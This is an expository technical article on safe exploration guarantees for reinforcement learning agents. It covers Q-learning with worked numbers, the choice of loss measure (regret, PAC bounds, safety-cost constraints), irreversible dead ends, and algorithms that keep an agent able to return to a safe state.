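# Safe exploration guarantees for reinforcement learning agents that learn value estimates while acting

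## How an agent learns values while it acts

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, a program that makes a series of decisions, learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. The agent might steer a robot through a warehouse or set the temperature of a chemical reactor. Many agents keep a table of estimates of how good each choice is, use it to choose actions, and update it based on the results. The estimates start as guesses, so some early choices are bad. If the agent learns while controlling real equipment rather than a simulator, those choices can waste fuel or spoil batches of chemicals.

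Exploration means trying actions whose results the agent does not yet know. A safe exploration guarantee is a mathematical limit on the harm exploration can do. It might limit the number of bad choices, or the probability that the agent ever enters a forbidden state. Every such guarantee depends on assumptions about the environment and the agent's initial guesses.

### States, actions and values

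The standard model is the Markov decision process. *Reinforcement Learning in Finite MDPs* (Strehl, Li and Littman, 2009) uses a version with five parts. The *states* are the situations the agent can be in, and each must contain everything about the past that matters for the future, which is what "Markov" refers to. The *actions* are the choices open to the agent. The *transition rule* gives the probability T(s′|s,a) that action a in state s leads to state s′. The *reward* is a single number the agent receives after each action, with an average R(s,a) that depends only on the state and the action. The *discount factor* γ, at least 0 and less than 1, sets how much later rewards count. A reward k steps further off counts γᵏ times as much, so with γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third of an immediate one.

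A *policy* is a rule for choosing actions. Its value in a state is the total discounted reward that the agent can expect from there:

V(s) = average of r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

If no single reward exceeds 1, this sum cannot exceed 1/(1−γ), which is 10 when γ = 0.9. Written as a function of the state, V is a *value function*, and V*(s) is the value under the best possible policy. The *Q-value* Q*(s,a) is the value of taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards:

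Q*(s,a) = R(s,a) + γ Σ T(s′|s,a) V*(s′), summed over the possible next states s′

An agent that had the true Q-values would not need to plan ahead, because it could take the action with the highest Q-value in its current state.

Suppose a delivery robot at a junction can take a lift or a corridor, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. The lift takes the parcel to a side door, which ends the job with a reward of 0.5. The corridor leads to a hall and earns no reward, but one more step from the hall delivers the parcel to the customer for a reward of 1. The lift therefore has a Q-value of 0.5 and the corridor a Q-value of 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, so each delivery by the lift earns 0.4 less in discounted reward.

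### One update, with numbers

The robot does not know these figures. It has estimates, and the best-known rule for correcting them is Q-learning. When the agent takes action a in state s, receives reward r and arrives in s′, it changes one entry in its table:

new Q(s,a) = (1 − α) × old Q(s,a) + α × [r + γ × the highest Q-value in s′]

The learning rate α sets how far the estimate moves towards the new evidence. Suppose α = 0.5 and the robot's estimates are 0.4 for the corridor and 0.6 for the last step from the hall. The robot takes the corridor and receives no reward. The term in brackets is 0 + 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54, so the corridor's estimate moves halfway there, from 0.4 to 0.47.

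That is still far below the true 0.9, because the rule corrects one estimate using another, and the estimate for the hall was also too low. The robot now takes the last step, receives 1, and raises the hall's estimate from 0.6 to 0.8. This change doesn't affect the corridor's estimate until the next trip, when it rises to about 0.6. The effect of a reward spreads backwards one state at a time, so in a long task the early estimates can stay wrong for many steps while the agent uses them to choose its actions.

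### Planning first, or learning on the way

One reason for an agent to act on estimates is that working out the best policy in advance can take too much computation, even with a complete and correct model of its surroundings. Classical search programs computed a whole solution before the first move, and for large problems the work grows exponentially. *Real-Time Heuristic Search*, a 1988 conference paper by Korf, borrowed two assumptions from game-playing programs, that the program looks only a limited distance ahead and that it must commit to each move within a fixed time. Starting before the solution was known led to extra moves. On the Eight Puzzle, a 3 × 3 frame of sliding tiles, a program that looked ten moves ahead needed 42 moves on average, while the best solutions averaged 21. On the 5 × 5 version it needed about 400, compared with Korf's estimate of 100 for the best solutions, but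 nobody had previously reported solving that puzzle by heuristic search.

The other obstacle is that the agent doesn't know the rewards and transition probabilities in advance. In the usual terminology, a planning algorithm receives these as input and a learning algorithm does not. A learner can find out what the corridor leads to only by going down it. Koenig states in *Exploring Unknown Environments with Real-Time Search or Reinforcement Learning* that, in both cases, no method that acts before it has completely solved its planning task can guarantee the shortest execution time right away. A guarantee can therefore only limit early loss, not prevent it entirely.

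Two research traditions came to this problem separately. Korf's line started from search under time pressure, and its standard reference is his article *Real-time heuristic search* (1990). Q-learning comes from Christopher Watkins's Cambridge thesis, *Learning from Delayed Rewards* (1989). Dynamic programming is the standard way to compute best policies from a known model. In a short memoir, *Turing Award 2025*, Watkins recalls reading a 1962 textbook on it and wondering what an animal living inside such a model could learn without being told its structure. *Learning to act using real-time dynamic programming* (Barto, Bradtke and Singh, 1995) joined the two lines with an algorithm that extends Korf's learning method to actions with uncertain results.

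### Greedy choice, random exploration and optimism

The simplest way to use estimates is to be *greedy*, which means always taking the action with the highest estimate. Suppose the robot starts with every estimate at 0 and breaks the first tie by taking the lift. With α = 0.5, the lift's estimate rises to 0.25 while the corridor's stays at 0, so the robot takes the lift again on every later delivery. Its estimate for the lift settles at the correct value of 0.5, but its estimate for the corridor never changes because the robot only corrects estimates for actions it tries. The robot loses 0.4 on every delivery by not taking the corridor, and it can't detect this loss from its experience.

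The problem is the starting guess of 0 for an action worth 0.9. An estimate is called *inadmissible* if it makes an action or a state look worse than it is. Such an estimate can keep the agent from gathering the evidence that would correct it. Korf gave the same reason for ruling out inadmissible estimates in search, where a program may never visit a state if its initial guess overestimates that state's distance from the goal.

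*Random exploration* is the common remedy. In its usual form, the agent picks a random action with a small probability ε and otherwise acts greedily. With ε = 0.1 and two actions, the robot goes down the corridor about once in twenty deliveries. The first trip leaves the corridor's estimate at 0, because the hall's estimate was still 0 when the robot got there. The next three trips raise it to 0.225, 0.45 and 0.62, and it overtakes the lift's estimate only after the last of these. On average this takes about eighty deliveries, some 76 of them by the lift, for a total loss of about 30. Losses continue after that, because one delivery in twenty still goes by the lift while the agent keeps making random picks. Random picks would also be a poor way to choose which steps to try in a place where one wrong step could wreck the robot.

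With *optimism*, every estimate starts at 1, above the true value of both routes, and the robot is purely greedy. If it tries the lift first, the lift's estimate drops to 0.75, so it switches to the corridor, which is still at 1. The first trip down the corridor lowers that estimate to 0.95, and later trips bring it towards 0.9 but never below. The robot therefore never takes the lift again, and its total lifetime loss is 0.4.

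The same reasoning applies to much larger problems. When a greedy agent with optimistic estimates picks an action, either the action is as good as estimated and the agent loses nothing, or the result is worse and the agent lowers its estimate. Each correction removes some of the overestimation in the table, which is limited to begin with. Researchers call this principle "optimism in the face of uncertainty", and Koenig points out that Korf's learning algorithm and many reinforcement learning methods share it. A proof requires further conditions, including that the agent can recover from any mistake and that the estimates stay optimistic when results are random.

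Starting with high estimates also wastes actions, and how many depends on how far the estimates exceed the true values. If the designer knows only that rewards lie between 0 and 1, the only safe starting value is the maximum possible value, 1/(1−γ), which is 10 here. From 10, the lift's estimate needs five visits to fall below 0.9, and the total loss grows from 0.4 to 2. Five wasted deliveries are tolerable, but in a large environment the agent wastes visits on every state and action that wrongly looks promising. In *Turing Award 2025*, Watkins describes a Q-learning agent in a grid of 500 × 500 cells that fell into roundabout "path habits" when its initial values were below the true ones and ε = 0.1. Initial values above the true ones would make it "pathologically exploratory", which Watkins considers harmless in a grid of that size but undesirable in a larger one.

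Optimism is not always the most efficient way to explore. Koenig studied a robot that searches for a goal on an unfamiliar map by always heading for the nearest unvisited place, treating every such place as a possible goal. Koenig constructed maps on which this robot's travel grows slightly faster than in proportion to the number of places. With depth-first search, which follows each branch to its end and then backs up, travel grows at most in proportion to the number of places. So a guarantee for an optimistic agent limits its losses but does not rule out that another agent could have lost less.

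### Which way optimism points

Search and reinforcement learning write optimism with opposite signs, and this causes a good deal of confusion between the two literatures. In search the agent tries to keep *cost* low, where cost is whatever the path uses up, such as steps or fuel. The initial estimate h(s), called a *heuristic*, is a guess at the cost still to come between state s and the nearest goal, and h*(s) is the true figure. In reinforcement learning the agent tries to collect reward, and Strehl and colleagues write U(s,a) for the initial estimate of a Q-value. An optimistic estimate, which both fields also call *admissible*, is one that is never worse than the truth:

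| Setting | Initial estimate | Optimistic if, everywhere | Harmful error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search, counted in costs | h(s) | h(s) ≤ h*(s) | cost set too high |
| Reinforcement learning, counted in rewards | U(s,a) | U(s,a) ≥ Q*(s,a) | reward set too low |

The two conditions agree because a cost is a negative reward. If action a costs c and always leads to s′, and the agent does not discount, the true Q-value is −(c + h*(s′)). The estimate U(s,a) = −(c + h(s′)) is then at least Q*(s,a) whenever h(s′) is at most h*(s′). "Optimistic" is a safer term than "overestimate" because it means the same thing in both fields, whereas overestimating cost is the harmful error in search and overestimating value is the harmless one in reinforcement learning.

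In work on safety, "cost" is also often used for a separate number, such as a count of collisions, that must stay under a permitted limit however much reward the agent collects. An agent can do well on reward and still exceed the limit on this *safety cost*.

### What convergence leaves open

Watkins and Dayan (1992) proved the classic theorem about Q-learning in *Q-Learning*. With probability 1, every estimate in the table converges to the true Q-value if the rewards are bounded, the learning rates shrink at a suitable pace, and the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often. Watkins and Dayan acknowledged that the last condition is strong, but said that no method could be guaranteed to find the best policy under a weaker one when outcomes are random.

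That condition is a problem for anyone responsible for the agent's behaviour, because it requires the agent to take every bad action repeatedly and takes no account of the damage. The theorem still applies to a robot that wrecks itself a thousand times before its estimates become perfect, as long as someone repairs it each time. Strehl and colleagues observe that convergence results of this kind guarantee nothing about performance after a finite amount of experience.

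Perfect estimates may not be the right goal. The optimistic robot left its estimate for the lift at 0.75 forever. This was wrong by 0.25, but the error did no harm because the robot had no further reason to take the lift. *PAC Reinforcement Learning Bounds for RTDP and Rand-RTDP* (Strehl, Li and Littman, 2006) therefore counts an agent's poor decisions rather than the errors in its table. It cites earlier experiments in which the agent already performed well even though its estimates took a long time to converge. The useful question is then what anyone can guarantee about the losses an agent suffers over a finite period, before its estimates are right.

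## Choosing which loss to bound

"Bounded loss" can mean a limit on the total loss, the number of bad decisions, the loss from the worst decision, or how often the agent breaks a safety rule. An agent can do well on one measure and badly on another, so anyone who gives or judges a guarantee has to know which loss it limits.

Suppose a chemical plant uses a learning program to choose the settings for a job of 1,000 batches. The best settings cost 10 per batch, and the choice for one batch has no effect on the next. One program uses the best settings 999 times but once picks settings that wreck the reactor, which costs an extra million. The crew installs a new reactor before the next batch. A second program overspends by 2 on every batch, and a third by 0.9. When the plant repeats the job, the first program makes no mistakes, while the other two have stopped learning and overspend by the same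 amounts as before.

| | One accident | 2 too much per batch | 0.9 too much per batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the first job | 1,010,000 | 12,000 | 10,900 |
| Cost until learning stops | 1,020,000 | 12,000 | 10,900 |
| Excess cost of the final job | 0% | 20% | 9% |
| Batches more than 1 worse than the best | 1 | 1,000 | 0 |
| Total excess in the first job (regret) | 1,000,000 | 2,000 | 900 |
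| Reactors wrecked | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The program that had the accident made only one bad choice and ended up with the best settings, but it cost the plant far more than the other programs did.

### Cost to the goal and cost until learning stops

Work on real-time search usually measures cost. Bulitko and Lee (2011), in *Learning in Real-Time Search*, use the example of a robot that is new in town and drives to work every morning. A *trial* is one trip from the start to the goal, and its cost is the sum of the costs of its actions:

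C = c(s₀,a₀) + c(s₁,a₁) + …, up to the goal

This cannot be less than h*(s₀), the cost of the best route. The robot then goes back to the start, keeping its corrected estimates, and sets out again. Learning has stopped once the robot completes a trial without changing any estimate. If that is trial n, the two other search measures are:

cost until convergence = C₁ + C₂ + … + Cₙ

suboptimality of the final route = Cₙ/h*(s₀) − 1

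A limit on the total cost until convergence does little to limit the cost of any single trip. If the best route costs 100, a total of 3,000 could come from one trip of 2,900 or twenty trips of 145, followed in either case by one trip on the best route.

In *Controlling the learning process of real-time heuristic search*, Shimbo and Ishida (2003) called the behaviour of real-time search agents "far from rational" during learning, because the agents fail to balance reaching the goal safely in the current trial against finding better routes over repeated trials. A robot that tries an unknown side street may arrive late today but find a faster route for next month. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how many more trips it will make, which the cost until convergence doesn't take into account. Shimbo and Ishida proposed ways to limit exploration both overall and within each trial.

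### Counting the bad steps

Kakade (2003), in *On the Sample Complexity of Reinforcement Learning*, asked at how many states an agent is exploring instead of exploiting what it knows. This led to a measure called the *sample complexity of exploration*. Let V^A(sₜ) be the discounted reward that the learner can expect from step t onwards if it goes on acting and learning as programmed. For a chosen margin ε, the measure is:

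N(ε) = the number of steps t at which V^A(sₜ) < V*(sₜ) − ε

An algorithm is *PAC-MDP* (probably approximately correct in Markov decision processes) if, with probability at least 1 − δ, N(ε) stays below a polynomial in the number of states, the number of actions, 1/ε, 1/δ and 1/(1−γ).

Strehl and colleagues point out that this criterion limits neither when the agent acts poorly nor how poorly it acts on those steps. A bad step can come after years of good performance, and any bad step can be the reactor accident. In the plant example, the accident counts as one bad step because the batches are independent, which amounts to γ = 0. With γ = 0.9, it could count as 132 bad steps, because V^A on the steps leading up to it already includes the coming loss. A loss ten times as large would add only 21 more.

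The count of bad steps does limit total loss if the designer knows the most that one step can lose. In *A Theoretical Analysis of Model-Based Interval Estimation*, Strehl and Littman (2005) define the loss at step t as V*(sₜ) minus the discounted reward the agent collects from then on, and average this over the run. Each bad step adds at most the maximum possible value to the sum, so the average becomes small over a long enough run. If the worst loss is a million, the plant would have to run a million batches to bring the average loss from one accident down to 1 per batch.

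Both of these measures compare the learner with the best policy starting from the learner's current state. Suppose the best policy earns 1 per step, and the robot earns the same for ten steps but on the tenth falls into a pit where no action earns anything. In the pit V* is 0, so lying there is optimal, and the sample complexity is at most 10 however long the robot stays.

### Regret

*Regret* compares the learner with an agent that has followed the best policy all along. Jaksch, Ortner and Auer (2010), in *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*, define it without discounting. If ρ* is the highest average reward per step that any policy can achieve in the long run, the regret after T steps is:

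Regret(T) = Tρ* − (r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T)

The robot in the pit has a regret of 990 after 1,000 steps, and its regret grows by 1 with every further step. Regret also reflects the full size of the reactor accident.

A bound on regret would not necessarily have prevented the accident. Jaksch and colleagues prove their bounds for rewards between 0 and 1, and the bounds grow in proportion to the range of the rewards. If one step can lose a million, the permitted regret is a million times larger. The bound for their algorithm, UCRL2, is also never less than 34√T times the range. For 1,000 steps that is 1,075 times the range, which is more than the agent could lose by choosing the worst possible action every time, so the bound only rules anything out on longer runs.

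Regret is also a sum, so a bound on it treats many small losses the same as a few large ones with the same total. Dann, Lattimore and Brunskill (2017), in *Unifying PAC and Regret*, give the example of drug treatment, where a doctor would want to distinguish a few severe complications from many minor side effects.

### How little one guarantee implies about another

Dann and colleagues worked out which guarantees imply which others. They consider learners that act in *episodes*, or runs of fixed length. Let Δₖ be how far the policy in episode k falls short of the best one. Regret is the sum of the Δₖ, and the sample complexity is the number of episodes in which Δₖ exceeds ε. An algorithm with a PAC guarantee can fall short by ε/2 in every episode, as the program that overspends by 0.9 does, so its regret grows without limit. Conversely, an algorithm can have low regret and still make infinitely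 many serious mistakes, as long as they become rare enough.

No algorithm can both limit its number of mistakes and keep its *expected* regret growing more slowly than time on every problem, even when it only has to choose between two slot machines. Suppose the machines pay out with probability 1/2 + ε and 1/2. To limit its mistakes, the learner must eventually stop playing the worse machine. But if that machine really paid out with probability 1/2 + 2ε, an unlucky early run could produce the same evidence. The learner would then give up the better machine for good and lose ε on every later play, so its average regret over all possible runs would grow in proportion to time. A regret bound that holds only with probability 1 − δ is compatible with a limit on mistakes, because it leaves out the unlucky runs.

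Dann and colleagues proposed *uniform-PAC*, a limit on the number of mistakes at every margin ε at once, which implies both an ordinary PAC guarantee and a high-probability regret bound. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Uniform Last-Iterate Guarantee for Bandits and Reinforcement Learning*, object that even this allows an extremely bad policy at some late time. Their alternative limits every round separately:

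with probability at least 1 − δ, Δₜ ≤ F(δ,t) for every round t

Here F shrinks as t grows, at best roughly in proportion to 1/√t. Algorithms that permanently discard an option once the evidence is against it can reach that rate. Standard optimistic algorithms cannot reach it when results are random, because they add an uncertainty bonus to each option's average, and the bonus for an option they have stopped trying slowly grows until they try it again. A per-round guarantee also cannot rule out a disastrous first choice, since the learner knows nothing about its options on the first round.

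A guarantee called "PAC" may not limit losses during learning, so its definition needs checking. Steier (2026), in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, argues that regret does not suit clinical trials because they cannot give patients a harmful treatment for thousands of episodes while an algorithm converges. Steier recommends PAC guarantees instead, but defines them as a promise that the algorithm will *output* a policy within ε of the best after N episodes. This protects later patients but does not limit the harm to patients treated during those N episodes.

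### Limits on a separate safety cost

All the measures so far combine every kind of harm into the reward. The alternative is to set a limit ξ on a separate safety cost, c(s,a). Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, compare seven ways of doing this. One of the most popular limits the expected total over an episode:

J(π) = average of c(s₀,a₀) + γc(s₁,a₁) + γ²c(s₂,a₂) + … ≤ ξ

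The *expected constraint violation* of a policy π is the amount by which J(π) exceeds the limit ξ, or zero if it doesn't. A learner uses many policies in succession, and its total violation depends on whether unused allowance in one episode can offset an excess in another. With a limit of 5, an episode at 10 and an episode at 0 add up to a violation of zero if it can and 5 if it can't.

An average can also hide large differences between runs of a single policy. *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021) gives an example in which going left earns 1 and does 1 unit of damage, while going right ends the episode. If average damage is limited to 5 units, the best policy goes left with probability 5/6 each time. About one episode in six then ends with no damage, and about one in six ends with 10 units or more. If the limit of 5 must hold in every episode, the best policy goes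 left exactly five times and then goes right.

Where one violation is already too many, the natural limit is on the probability that it ever happens:

P(the agent enters an unsafe state at any step) ≤ δ

The words "at any step" are essential. If each step carries an independent one-in-a-thousand risk of a violation, the agent has a 63% chance of at least one in 1,000 steps.

The probability of ever entering an unsafe state is at most the expected number of steps spent in one, so limiting that number to 0.01 also limits the probability to 1%. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that a suitably chosen safety cost can imply a limit on probability, but that the two formulations are not equivalent. If future costs are discounted, the same limit on expected cost no longer guarantees that the probability is low. With γ = 0.9, a disaster at step 100 adds less than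 0.00003 to the expected cost, so a policy that always ends in disaster there could satisfy a limit of 0.01.

A guarantee may also cover only the agent's final policy. Wachi and colleagues distinguish algorithms that aim for safety after convergence, which usually limit cumulative cost, from those that also guarantee safety during training, which usually limit the cost at each step. *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) is the strictest, requiring the limits to hold with probability 1 even during training. According to Wachi and colleagues, stricter constraints usually mean less reward.

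### Three definitions of safe exploration

These limits leave open what should count as unsafe. Moldovan and Abbeel, in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, a 2011 workshop paper, proposed three answers, each meant to hold throughout exploration with a high probability that the user chooses:

- **The agent can always get back.** It must stay in the part of the environment from which it can return to its starting point. A robot crawling through an earthquake site, for example, must not get stuck in the rubble.
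- **Expected reward stays above a minimum.** A chemical plant that experiments with its process must still bring in enough revenue to cover its expenses.
- **The agent stays within a set of states that an expert has declared safe.** Experienced pilots can specify ranges of position, speed and tilt from which a robot helicopter would land safely if its controls were shut off.

The reactor accident shows how much these requirements differ. It is acceptable under the requirement to be able to return, because the crew replaced the reactor and the plant kept running. But it would break any sensible revenue minimum and take the plant outside any reasonable safe set.

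Moldovan and Abbeel put all three into one mathematical form:

maximise the expected exploration reward, subject to expected safety reward ≥ b

The safety reward could be the plant's revenue, or it could be defined so that its expected value is the probability of staying safe. If no policy meets the minimum b, the agent stops exploring and maximizes the safety reward. The expectations average over all the environments the agent considers possible, weighted by how likely it initially believes each one to be, so the guarantee depends on how accurate those beliefs are. Finding the best policy is NP-hard in general, which means that no known method solves every large case efficiently, so Moldovan and Abbeel use approximations.

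### Which measure suits which task

| Task | Measure to bound | What the bound leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A single trip, such as one urgent delivery | Cost to the goal | Whether later trips improve |
| The same trip many times, with a fixed budget for learning | Cost until convergence | How bad any one trip is |
| Many decisions, each with a small and known worst loss | Sample complexity of exploration | When the bad steps come and how bad they are |
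| A long-running service where gains can make up for losses, such as choosing advertisements | Regret | Whether the loss comes all at once |
| A series of patients, where later ones should benefit from earlier results | A limit on the shortfall in every round | The first rounds |
| Repairable harm, such as wear on a machine | Expected safety cost | How much single runs vary |
| Harm that nobody can repair | Probability of any violation during the whole of learning | How much reward the agent gives up |

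## Checking whether mistakes can be undone

Nobody can limit a learner's total loss without knowing something about the environment beforehand. Two environments can look identical until the learner tries a new action that is the best choice in one and fatal in the other.

### Two worlds that look the same

Suppose the delivery robot knows a route that earns 0.5 per step, and has never entered a nearby passage. In world A, the passage leads to a hall where the robot can earn 1 per step forever. In world B, it leads to a shaft where the robot earns nothing and cannot climb out. The robot sees the same things in both worlds until it goes in, so a given program enters at the same step in both.

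Say it enters after τ steps out of T. In world A, it has lost 0.5 on each of the τ steps it waited. In world B, the best policy never leaves the known route, so the robot loses 0.5 on each of the T − τ steps it spends in the shaft:

regret in A + regret in B = 0.5τ + 0.5(T − τ) = 0.5T

Over 1,000 steps the regrets in the two worlds add up to 500, so the regret is at least 250 in one of them. A robot that never enters, for example, has a regret of 0 in world B and 500 in world A. Choosing when to enter at random doesn't help, because the average regrets still add up to 500. Since the sum grows in proportion to the number of steps, T, no program can keep its regret growing more slowly than T in both worlds.

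Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues call a similar example the "Heaven or Hell" problem in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025). They find that researchers avoid the problem by assuming the agent can recover from every error, giving it prior knowledge, or letting it ask for help. Some also choose a measure, such as the sample complexity of exploration, that stops counting losses once the robot is in the shaft.

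A search program can face the same problem even with a correct model of its surroundings, because it must move before it has looked far enough ahead. Cserna, Doyle and colleagues (2018) proved in *Avoiding Dead Ends in Real-Time Heuristic Search* that no real-time algorithm can keep its agent safe in every domain or reach the goal in every domain. Their proof uses a forked path with the only goal at the end of one branch and a dead end on the other. If the program can examine k states before each move, and each branch starts with k + 1 states that have identical estimates, it can't tell the branches apart before choosing one. Whichever branch it picks, there is a domain in which the goal lies on the other.

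### How optimism leads into the pit

An optimistic agent is especially exposed to this danger. Suppose the robot knows a road to the goal that costs 5. It is also next to a square it has never seen, which is actually a pit. Entering the square costs 1, and the robot estimates the remaining cost from there as 0. The robot enters the pit because the estimated total of 1 + 0 = 1 is less than 5.

The robot's estimate of 0 for the pit was admissible because it did not exceed the true cost of reaching the goal from there, which is infinite. Any finite estimate for a dead end is admissible for the same reason. The robot will now keep raising its estimate for the pit forever, but it can no longer use what it learns. The standard bound on total cost for LRTA*, Korf's learning algorithm, becomes infinite when the agent can reach a dead end.

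An initial estimate above 4 would have kept the robot on the road. But if the square had been a shortcut with a remaining cost of 1, the same estimate would have been inadmissible, and the robot would have kept taking the road at a total cost of 5 instead of the shortcut at a total cost of 2.

Real heuristics can have this flaw. Cserna and colleagues tested search programs on a racetrack, where a vehicle can change its speed by only one unit per step in each direction. Their heuristic divided the distance to the finish by an estimate of the vehicle's highest reachable speed. The heuristic is admissible, but they describe it as "inherently dangerous" because it favours states close to the finish, where the vehicle is likely to be going too fast to avoid a crash.

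### Trying everything

Small risks add up over untried actions just as they do over steps. An agent that tries 100 unknown actions, each with an independent 1% chance of trapping it, has a 63% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of getting trapped. To keep the total below 1%, the risk per action could be only about one in 10,000. If the agent never stops trying unknown actions, no fixed risk per action above zero will keep the total below 1%.

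Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) proved a formal version of this in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*. An agent is *asymptotically optimal* if, in every environment that a computer program could describe, its performance approaches the best still possible from wherever it has ended up. This is a weak guarantee, since an agent at the bottom of a shaft can satisfy it. Even so, they proved that an asymptotically optimal agent will, with probability 1, either be destroyed or lose the ability to destroy itself. They call the second outcome incapacitation, because a capable agent in the real world normally has some way of destroying itself.

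The proof applies the two-worlds argument repeatedly. Suppose the agent has tried a course of action n times and then gives it up for good. Another environment behaves identically up to that point, but in it one more try brings the maximum reward forever. An agent that is asymptotically optimal in every environment therefore has to try again, and the same reasoning applies after every further attempt. If each attempt has at least a probability ε of destroying the agent, the chance of surviving n attempts is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which shrinks to zero as n grows.

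The theorem assumes that the true environment offers no way to collect near-maximum reward forever. It also concerns only the infinite long run and doesn't specify when the destruction will happen. A designer can avoid the result by giving up asymptotic optimality, for example with an agent that maximises expected reward under its initial beliefs. Cohen and colleagues give an example in which one action always earns 0.5, while another earns 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on. The agent initially believes there is a 50% chance that this step will never come. With a discount factor of 0.9, a policy that tries the second action once at the start has an expected value of 0.5875, against 0.5 for never trying it. If the agent tries at step 100 and fails, the chance that the action will ever earn 1 falls to 1 in 103. Further tries are then no longer worth the lost reward, so the agent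 has a reason to stop, though it may miss the higher reward forever.

### The assumptions behind the classic theorems

The classic theorems avoid the problem by assuming that the agent can always get back to where it was. *Exploration with and without a Map*, by Koenig and Simmons, shows that a Q-learning agent that starts with every estimate at 0 and receives a reward of −1 for each action reaches a goal within a number of steps that grows at most with the cube of the number of states. The result assumes that the states are *strongly connected*, meaning that every state can be reached from every other. The agent may be unable to reverse an action directly, as long as it can return by another route. Without this assumption, its first action could take it to a state from which it can never reach the goal.

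Bulitko and Lee assume instead that every action has a reverse action, possibly at a different cost, and that some route leads from the start to a goal. A goal then always stays reachable, because the agent can retrace its steps to the start and take that route. Many route-finding problems and puzzles meet these conditions. They leave it to future research to apply their results where undoing one action takes a more complicated sequence of others.

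When outcomes are random, the usual assumption is *ergodicity*, which here means that for any two states, some policy gets the agent from one to the other with probability 1. Moldovan and Abbeel put it informally as "any mistake can be forgiven eventually". The regret bounds of Jaksch and colleagues depend on a similar condition. Theorems about learning in episodes assume that the agent is put back at the start after each run, which has much the same effect. This is easy in a simulator but may be impossible with a real vehicle.

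Moldovan and Abbeel complain that researchers present ergodicity, the assumption that every mistake is recoverable, as a harmless technicality, although it rarely holds in interesting practical problems. For example, a robot helicopter cannot repair itself after a crash. Cohen and colleagues add that wrongly assuming ergodicity has unusually severe consequences. An algorithm designed for one kind of random noise often does only slightly worse with another, but one designed for recoverable mistakes may fail catastrophically when a mistake cannot be undone.

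Anyone checking these assumptions should also ask how much is lost during recovery and how long it takes. The reactor accident is compatible with all of them, and they require only that recovery happen eventually, which could take a year.

### Requiring a way back

Where some mistakes are permanent, the natural safeguard is Moldovan and Abbeel's requirement that the agent can get back. To make it exact, the 2012 conference version of their work supposes that someone recalls the agent at a random moment T, perhaps because a helicopter is running out of fuel. An exploration policy is *δ-safe* if there is a return policy for which:

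average probability of getting back to s₀ from the state at time T ≥ δ

Here s₀ is the home state, and the average is over both chance events and the environments the agent considers possible. With δ = 0.98, the agent accepts a 2% chance of being unable to get home.

Moldovan and Abbeel use small examples to show that simpler definitions fail. A list of safe states isn't always enough, because the danger can depend on how often the agent passes through a state and what it does there. It also isn't enough for a way back to exist in every possible environment, because an agent that knows one of two doors leads home, but not which one, may choose the wrong door.

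The agent also cannot replace its uncertainty with an average. Suppose it thinks a gate is equally likely to open every time or never. A planner that uses the average would treat each push as an independent 50% chance and calculate a 99.9% probability that at least one of ten pushes opens the gate, when the correct probability is 50%.

Because the exact problem is NP-hard, Moldovan and Abbeel replace the condition for δ-safety with a stricter one that a computer can check efficiently. Their planner does use the average transition probabilities, written p below, but subtracts a penalty for every action whose true probabilities P are uncertain:

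penalty(s,a) = Σ average of max(0, p(s′|s,a) − P(s′|s,a)), summed over the possible next states s′

Suppose climbing a certain slope either always works or never does, and the agent is 80% confident that it works. The penalty is then 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32. An action with known odds has no penalty, even if its outcome is random. The planner works out the best return policy, then the best exploration policy that keeps the penalised probability of return above δ. It repeats both calculations after every step, using what the agent has just seen.

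The penalty makes the agent more cautious than δ requires. In one test on a grid, a step east had an 80% chance of leaving a way back, but the agent took it only when δ was 0.6 or lower, because the method had doubled the estimated risk of failure.

The main experiment simulated a rover on a 2 km by 1 km area of Mars for 15,000 steps. The rover could descend slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb only 5, so it could easily enter a crater and be unable to leave. It started with height measurements from orbit and took more accurate ones as it drove. Moldovan and Abbeel scored each run by how much it reduced the uncertainty of the height map, measured as entropy:

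| Required probability of return | Reduction in uncertainty | Planning time per step |
|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 7,680 | 5.9 seconds |
| 0.90 | 12,660 | 10.9 seconds |
| 0.70 | 35,975 | 4.6 seconds |
| None | 3,214 | 1.6 seconds |

The unrestricted rover learned the least because it soon got stuck in a crater. A rover that required a 0.98 probability of return but calculated it from the simple average did just as badly. Similarly, in random grid worlds, the safety requirement increased the share of squares the agent explored. So caution doesn't always reduce learning when the environment contains traps.

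No plan on the Martian map met a requirement of 1.0, so certainty was not possible. The published algorithm also treats the current position as home each time it makes a new plan, and it allows each plan a new risk of up to 1 − δ. Limiting the risk of each plan to 2% therefore does not by itself limit the risk of a mission made up of thousands of plans.

### Keeping a safe state within reach

A real-time search program has a model of its actions, so it can look for an escape route before it moves. Cserna and colleagues first tested LSS-LRTA*, a modern relative of Korf's algorithm that searches an area around the agent and heads for the most promising state on the edge of that area. It often crashed on the racetrack and in a traffic game where the agent crosses a grid full of moving obstacles. It was still unsafe when it could examine 1,000 states in the time one action takes.

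An alternative, SafeRTS, needs the user to supply a test that recognises some states as safe. On the racetrack, a state is safe if the vehicle is standing still. In the traffic game, it is safe if the agent is in a bunker that obstacles bounce off. The program divides its planning time between two searches, one for progress towards the goal and one for a path from the most promising state to a safe one. It gives the second search a budget of ten states at first and doubles the budget after each failure. It moves towards a promising state only as far as a state from which it has found a path to safety.

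Cserna and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, the agent moves only between safe states and eventually reaches the goal. The number of states must be finite, every action must have at least some minimum cost, and the heuristic must be admissible and consistent, meaning that it never falls by more than the cost of a move. The start and the goal must be safe, the agent must be able to wait in any safe state, and a route must lead from every safe state to the goal. The guarantee depends heavily on this last condition, in which the user promises that no state marked safe is a dead end.

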